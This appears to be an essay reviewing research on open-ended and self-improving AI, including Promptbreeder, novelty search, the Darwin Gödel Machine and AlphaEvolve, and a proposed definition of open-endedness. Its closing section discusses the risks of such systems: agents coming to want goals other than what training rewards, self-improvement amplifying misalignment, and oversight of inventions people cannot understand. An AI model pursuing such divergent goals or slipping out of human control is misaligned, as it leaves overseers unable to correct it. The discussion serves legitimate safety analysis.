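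Promptbreeder has unlimited heredity. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word-parts, a 50-piece prompt has about 10<sup>224</sup> possible forms, far more than the 100-base strand of genetic material. But a run evolves towards one score on one set of questions and ends when that score levels off. Anything that doesn't affect the score can also decay. When units carried worked examples along with their prompts, most of the performance came from the examples, and the prompts often drifted into nonsense. In one unit evolved for an arithmetic test, the first prompt was a pair of dates.

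Fernando and colleagues named two limits of the system. First, its procedure is fixed, so evolution can change what the two task-prompts say but cannot add a third or make one depend on the outcome of another. Second, it "does not invent new (auxiliary) ways of evaluating" its variants, which they contrasted with human thought. They still hoped for increasingly open-ended systems that improve themselves through language, and expected the approach to work better with larger models.

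Later work on prompt evolution has mostly improved how new prompts are generated. GEPA, a 2025 system by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues, has a language model read the record of an attempt, including any error messages, and describe what went wrong before it revises the prompt. Agrawal's team reported better results than a leading reinforcement learning method with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. These mutations draw on much more information than Promptbreeder's, but the prompts are still scored on an outside task.

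### A drive to be understood

In his next papers, Fernando looked for a source of evaluation in the relations between agents. *The Origin and Function of External Representations*, which he published with Simon Osindero and Dylan Banarse in 2024, is about public signs that stand for something, such as gestures, drawings and words. In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) summarise one of the 2024 paper's findings, that each major expansion of such media, from early stone-age marks to computer code, coincided with new ways for people to monitor and report their own thinking. The coincidence does not establish which caused which.

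Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, proposed that humans are intrinsically motivated to understand others and to be understood, meaning that they generate the reward for it themselves. They suggested that this motivation evolved through the Baldwin effect. In their account, early humans who had to coordinate to survive benefited from learning to do so quickly, and over time people came to enjoy mutual understanding for its own sake.

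They tested possible forms of this drive in a simulation of the perceptual crossing experiment. In the human version, two people each move a dot around a circle and feel the same buzz whether it crosses the other person's dot, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other person's dot at a set distance. Both people feel the buzz only when the two dots meet. Pairs still find each other and spend most of their time interacting. Earlier simulations had rewarded agents for being close to each other, which assumes the other agent's location is already known.

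The drive to understand was a curiosity reward. Each agent predicts, with confidence *p*, whether the next moment will bring a buzz. It receives a reward of 1 − *p* if right and *p*<sup>*n*</sup> if wrong. With *n* = 2, a prediction made with 90% confidence gets 0.1 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The agent therefore seeks situations that look predictable but can still surprise it.

Curiosity did not give the agents a lasting preference for each other's company, though another agent might seem the ideal source of such surprises. They could always find a way to move around an object that exposed a weakness in their predictions.

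The drive to be understood came in three versions. The first rewarded an agent for copying the pattern of buzzes that the other had just produced, and for being copied. The second rewarded an agent for influencing what the other did next and for being influenced by it, using mutual information, a measure of how much one event reveals about another. The third kept this reward but delayed every action by two steps, so the agents had to anticipate each other to respond in time. All three led the agents to spend more time with each other than with the object or the shadow.

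The rewards partly guarantee this result, because they require the agent to sense a change while it is standing still, and a fixed object can never cause one. The agents' preference for each other over the shadows is more informative, since shadows also move, but the agent a shadow belongs to senses nothing when another agent crosses it. Fernando and colleagues acknowledged that they had hard-coded which events count, and that the agents learned habits specific to one partner.

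A second experiment is more relevant to open-endedness. One agent saw a signal showing which half of the circle its partner should occupy, and only that agent was rewarded when the partner was there. The partner did not cooperate without the social reward. With it, the first agent learned to guide the partner to the correct half, in effect rewarding it with interaction. This guidance worked less well when the researchers removed the reward for being influenced, although the same change had not reduced contact between the agents in the earlier test. So the agents could take on a task that rewarded only one of them, without the programmer writing a task reward for the other. The researchers still wrote the formula for the social reward, but what counts as success for one agent now depends partly on what the other does, which is a small step beyond Promptbreeder's fixed scoring.

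The agents also did not invent any signs that refer to other things. Fernando and colleagues treated that as a separate and much stricter test, which this simulation could not provide because it contains nothing for two agents to talk about.

### Would a language model invent language?

In the same paper, Fernando and colleagues imagine infants raised on a desert island by machines, without human contact, and ask whether they would develop language. They state that a model trained to predict text, such as ChatGPT, "will not reinvent language if not exposed to language data". In their view, which they did not test, such a model can pass on the tradition of language but lacks the drive to be understood that it would need to create one.

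The first part is almost certainly true of a model trained only to predict. If its data contained no language, inventing some would not reduce its errors, and it would have nobody to talk to. But the infants also differ from the model in having one another, bodies and needs. A fairer comparison would put a group of artificial agents in a shared world where communicating helps them. The paper cites experiments in which agents with a shared reward developed ways of communicating, so the lack of interaction and reward may be enough to explain the model's failure, without appeal to a special drive to be understood. ChatGPT is also trained with rewards based on human feedback, but only after it has learned language.

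The best human evidence on whether language can be created from nothing comes from deaf children without access to sign language, who invent gesture systems known as homesign. Homesign is consistent with an inborn drive to communicate, but as Fernando and colleagues point out, these children can watch people who already use language. Even if a model could never create a language from nothing, it might still extend the one it has with new terms, notations and conventions. That ability matters more for open-ended AI than inventing a language does, and the desert island argument does not cover it.

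In their June 2025 paper on consciousness, Fernando and colleagues suggest why such invention might never stop. They estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, while reading conveys about 190. They call this a gap of two orders of magnitude, but by their own figures it is nearly five. Because of this gap, no word or picture can convey an experience in full, so people who want to be understood will always have a reason to try again. This explains why people would keep trying better than it explains why they would try anything new, since they could go on failing in the same few ways. The argument also needs an account of how a partial success becomes the starting point for the next attempt.

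Fernando has written much less about general AI than about evolution, art and communication. In the 2021 art paper, he and his co-authors wrote that "some of us believe" algorithms could eventually reproduce even an artist's motive for making art. They also warned that their critic model repeated social biases from the web. Fernando does not appear to have published a view on the wider risks of general AI.

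## The wider case that superhuman AI needs open-endedness

Fernando has written little about superhuman AI. The larger claims come mainly from Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Hughes. Some are that open-endedness is a promising route to advanced AI, and others are that any superhuman AI must be open-ended.

### Searching without an objective

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, blamed objectives for much of the stagnation in artificial evolution. A search that rewards only better performance will throw away a precursor to wings, because the precursor doesn't yet help. Stanley and Lehman's alternative, novelty search, compares each candidate's behaviour with what came before and gives more offspring to those that differ. They tried it on simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, and it produced robots that on average walked significantly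 better than robots bred for walking.

Their best-known example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing an appealing image from a small set and seeing mutated versions of it. Visitors eventually published results that others could develop further. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, used a record of 9,758 images published between 2008 and about 2016. The published ancestors of one car include a face, an eye and a frog, and someone trying to breed a car would probably have discarded the frog.

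Evolutionary algorithms given a finished Picbreeder image as their target generally fail to reach it, which supports Stanley and Lehman's argument. But Earle and colleagues also cite work in which gradient descent reproduced such images well after the researchers fixed the network's structure. An objective can therefore be a poor guide for one search method and a good one for another. Novelty search also needs someone to decide which differences count, such as differences in gait.

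In 2017 Stanley and colleagues suggested only that open-endedness "could even be a path to AI, or *the* path to AI". They shared Fernando's starting point, that evolution has already produced intelligence once. But they thought that selection and competition are more useful for explaining evolution than for building it, and that a single neural network might be open-ended without any evolution. Fernando, by contrast, had looked for copying and heredity inside the brain. His Promptbreeder also selects prompts by their score on a fixed task, the practice that Stanley and Lehman criticised.

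### Algorithms that generate AI

In 2019 Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn how to build a general AI instead of leaving the design to people. They would search for network architectures and learning algorithms, and also generate the tasks the AI learns from. In lecture slides, Clune named generating problems and switching between goals as the key to innovation in science and technology.

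POET, a system from the same year, shows how this can work. It pairs each simulated agent with a terrain, mutates the terrains to make new challenges, and periodically moves agents between terrains. Some agents eventually crossed terrains they could not learn to cross through direct training. Fernando had also tried to evolve problems and solutions together in his 2013 robot project, but the games became trivial. POET's designers limited it to one kind of problem, which made useful variation easier to produce but meant it would eventually run out of new terrains.

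Clune's programme doesn't strictly require endless novelty. An algorithm designed to build a machine that passes the Turing test, which requires passing for a human in conversation, could stop once it succeeded. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, but their thesis concerns AI that exceeds human ability.

### A definition of open-endedness

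Eight Google DeepMind researchers, including Rocktäschel but not Fernando, wrote that paper. The thesis is theirs, though they cite Promptbreeder as an example of language models improving themselves.

In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as pictures, proofs or game strategies. An observer studies every artifact up to time *t* and then predicts the one that will appear at a later time *T*. The loss, ℓ(*t*, *T*), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E denotes its average over chance.

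The system is novel if

∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T*′ > *T*: E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, then for every future artifact there is a later one that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

∀*T*, ∀*t* < *t*′ < *T*: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

A system is learnable for an observer if seeing more of its history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. It is open-ended for that observer if it is also novel.

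Hughes and colleagues apply this definition to a television showing random noise. At first the observer learns how often each shade appears. After that, every frame is equally hard to predict, so the noise is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the observer may keep being surprised, but the television isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one. The definition also excludes the program that prints whole numbers in order, since an observer who has worked out the rule makes no more errors.

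Some dull systems still meet the definition. Suppose a dot moves one step left or right at random every second. The best forecast of its future position is its present one, and the expected squared error equals the number of seconds ahead. An observer who stops watching at second 10 has an expected error of 10 for second 20 and 20 for second 30, so the dot is novel. Watching until second 20 reduces the error for second 30 to 10, so the dot is also learnable. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's choice of loss determine what is interesting, so they could exclude the dot by choosing an observer who doesn't care about its position. But that leaves the old difficulty of saying what is interesting.

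Their main positive example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, whose artifacts are the successive strategies it developed in training. Expert players found its moves surprising and could improve by studying them, yet later versions beat players who had learned from earlier ones. AlphaGo was therefore open-ended to an expert, but only within Go. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would eventually be unable to follow it.

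One objection to this dependence on the observer is that almost anything could count as open-ended to somebody. Hughes and colleagues answer that whether a system is open-ended becomes an objective, testable question once the observer is fixed. They prioritize human observers because they want AI to make discoveries that people can use. Stanley and colleagues had also accepted some subjectivity, giving the example of a bicycle's gears, which are an innovation only in a world with hills that somebody wants to climb.

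### From the definition to "essential"

The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended has roughly five steps:

1. Artificial superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a superhuman system must be capable of it too.
3. A model trained on a fixed collection of data is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the collection would find nothing new in the model's output.
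4. Nobody is likely to be able to collect, efficiently and in advance, data that would teach a model to invent. People seldom record how they arrive at discoveries, and an inventor has to respond to what it has already made and to what its observers now know.
5. The model must therefore generate new data as it goes, by trying things and testing them against evidence, as scientists do.

Hughes and colleagues think that language models and similar systems supply a broad sense of what people find interesting, which earlier open-ended algorithms lacked. They suggest four ways of combining these systems with open-ended algorithms: reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic generation of tasks, and evolutionary algorithms, for which they again cite Promptbreeder.

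The first two steps are about what a superhuman system can do, and the other three are about how to build one. If the tasks that define superhuman intelligence include invention, the second step is almost true by definition. The later steps are empirical, and Hughes and colleagues word them more cautiously than their title. In their view, a combination with open-ended algorithms is "the fastest path". They also expected progress from scaling up models on passively collected data to level off soon.

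Hughes and colleagues' preference for human observers creates a further difficulty. A system might become so advanced that people could learn nothing from its inventions, and it would then no longer be open-ended to them by the definition, however superhuman it was. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a system might still be open-ended to itself, and that people shouldn't want to build one they can't follow. The reply is reasonable, but it makes open-endedness to humans a condition for useful and safe superhuman AI more than for superhuman AI in general.

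Fernando's 2025 work on the drive to be understood also gives a second party an important role. The observer in Hughes's definition watches from outside, but the other agent in Fernando's simulations takes part and changes what counts as success. Fernando did not present the drive to be understood as a requirement for superhuman AI.

Rocktäschel (2025) took the stronger position in *Open-Endedness and World Models* that pursuing superintelligence "requires a shift" from optimising narrow objectives towards open-endedness. The abstract of a related ICLR keynote, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, lists self-referential prompt engineering among the practical results achieved. Promptbreeder is work of this kind, but Rocktäschel and his co-authors warned in its paper that the system could not invent new ways of judging its prompts. Rocktäschel and Clune have since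 co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence. Its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, called self-improvement through open-ended algorithms the fastest path to superintelligence. This is a weaker claim than saying that superintelligence requires open-endedness, and the people making it have a commercial stake in it.

### Programs that evolve programs

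The Darwin Gödel Machine is among the most direct tests of whether keeping stepping stones helps. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes instead of requiring proof that they would help. Clune and Robert Lange, a researcher at the Japanese company Sakana AI, were among the co-authors.

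The system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The researchers' program then tests the new agent on programming tasks. A new agent that can still edit code joins an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The program favours high-scoring agents with few offspring as the next parents, but it can choose any agent in the archive.

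After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks tested from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout. The improvements carried over to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

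Zhang and colleagues ran one version without the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest one, and another in which the agent making the changes never improved. The full system beat both. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. This is good evidence that an archive helps, although a single run took about two weeks and was expensive. It is weaker evidence of open-endedness, because the tasks and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

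AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, evolves programs that solve problems in mathematics and computing. A language model mutates the better programs and an evaluator scores the results. Its best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

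Lange regards this reliance on a given problem as the main limitation. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026), he argued that solving one problem may first require inventing a different one. The matrix result matters partly because the method can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, but systems like AlphaEvolve aren't built to find such connections between problems. Lange wants problems and solutions to evolve together, as in POET, in a process that could run for years. His interviewer objected that people would still have designed the code that makes the problems harder. Lange replied that a system people design can still find things they never thought of. This is true of AlphaGo, but its designers knew what counted as winning. A system that invents its own problems also needs some way to tell which are worth solving.

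### Picbreeder with AI agents

Earle and colleagues tested that kind of judgement by rerunning Picbreeder with vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, in place of the visitors. Each agent started with random images or one from the shared archive, bred images for 20 generations by choosing from 15 each time, and then published one with a title. Nobody told the agents what to aim for. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

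They measured how closely the archive's images matched 1,824 everyday objects (recall), how varied the images looked (visual coverage), and how varied their computer-written captions were (semantic coverage). Higher scores are better.

| Who chose the images | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| AI agents, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
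| AI agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With standard settings, the agents made recognisable images, but their archive was hardly more varied than one produced by chance. They kept returning to the same few images and published dozens of near-copies. They also moved in smaller steps than people did. One of their cars, for example, descended from an abstract bird through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

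Giving the agents different personalities, each described in a short prompt, seems to have closed much of the gap. The agents beat the human visitors on semantic coverage. However, 10–20% of the images in these archives were grey, noisy patterns that depicted nothing, and the captioning model probably gave them varied but mistaken descriptions. Fernando had met a similar problem in 2021, when the score for "scream" kept rising as the picture became less recognisable.

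Replacing a quarter of the agents' choices with random ones also increased variety without reducing recall, though it left the images less refined. More memory didn't reliably help. Agents that could see their last ten steps filled several archives with near-identical soda cans. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results show that a model can encode a great deal about what people like and still explore poorly, but they come from one small world of images and from models that are no longer the best available.

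### Solving problems that people chose

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to fit into the case for open-endedness. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that no method could solve it in substantially fewer than *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, but the new one reduces the exponent to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. The gains are tiny in practice, but many other results in computer science relied on these assumptions. Vassilevska Williams wrote in an October 2026 note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman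 then simplified and strengthened.

A critic can argue from this that AI is already making major discoveries without an open-ended process that invents its own goals. The proof isn't a clean test of Hughes and colleagues' prediction, because they were writing about models trained only on passive data, and today's leading models also learn by trial and reward. It fits part of their definition, since it overturned what experts had assumed and those experts could build on it, but the definition also requires an endless sequence of such results.

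Defenders can also answer that the model did not have to choose the problems, because computer scientists had already identified these two as important. Hughes had made finding problems central to a 2025 talk, according to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025). The reply is fair, but it narrows the thesis considerably. A system that could solve almost any problem people gave it, better than any person could, would be superhuman by most standards even if it never chose a problem itself. To maintain that open-endedness is essential, defenders have to include choosing good problems among the tasks a superhuman system must excel at.

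### Creativity and control

A system that invents its own problems may be harder to control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents come to want. In ordinary machine learning the first two are nearly the same, because a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is only a guess about what will lead to useful inventions. The agents may also come to want something other than what the search rewards, just as natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction but produced humans who use contraception.

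Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such departures are always bad. They credit much of what is valuable in human life, including justice and creativity, to people's ability to pursue ends other than reproduction. But this doesn't help a designer who needs to know beforehand which ends an agent will adopt. They compare the choice to one between two societies. One lets scientists study and share anything, so it will discover more, possibly including new weapons. The other has a central agency control scientists' work, which may prevent some of the harm but also much of the progress.

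Hughes and colleagues took up the problem in 2024. People can't oversee inventions they don't understand, and nobody knew how to steer an open-ended system towards a goal without making it less open-ended. Hughes and colleagues therefore treated human understanding and control as minimum requirements for any such system worth building. These requirements are difficult to meet because, under their own definition, the better a system meets the novelty condition, the less its observers can predict what they will have to check.

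Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They found no harmful behaviour, but warned that repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment if the benchmark doesn't measure safety. Their precautions suited a coding agent with a fixed test and a fixed procedure for choosing parents, but may not be enough for systems that can rewrite more of the process.

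In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune admits to losing sleep over the question. Clune still considers the risks of superintelligence tremendous and thinks open-ended algorithms pose distinctive risks because they are creative, but co-founded Recursive Superintelligence anyway.
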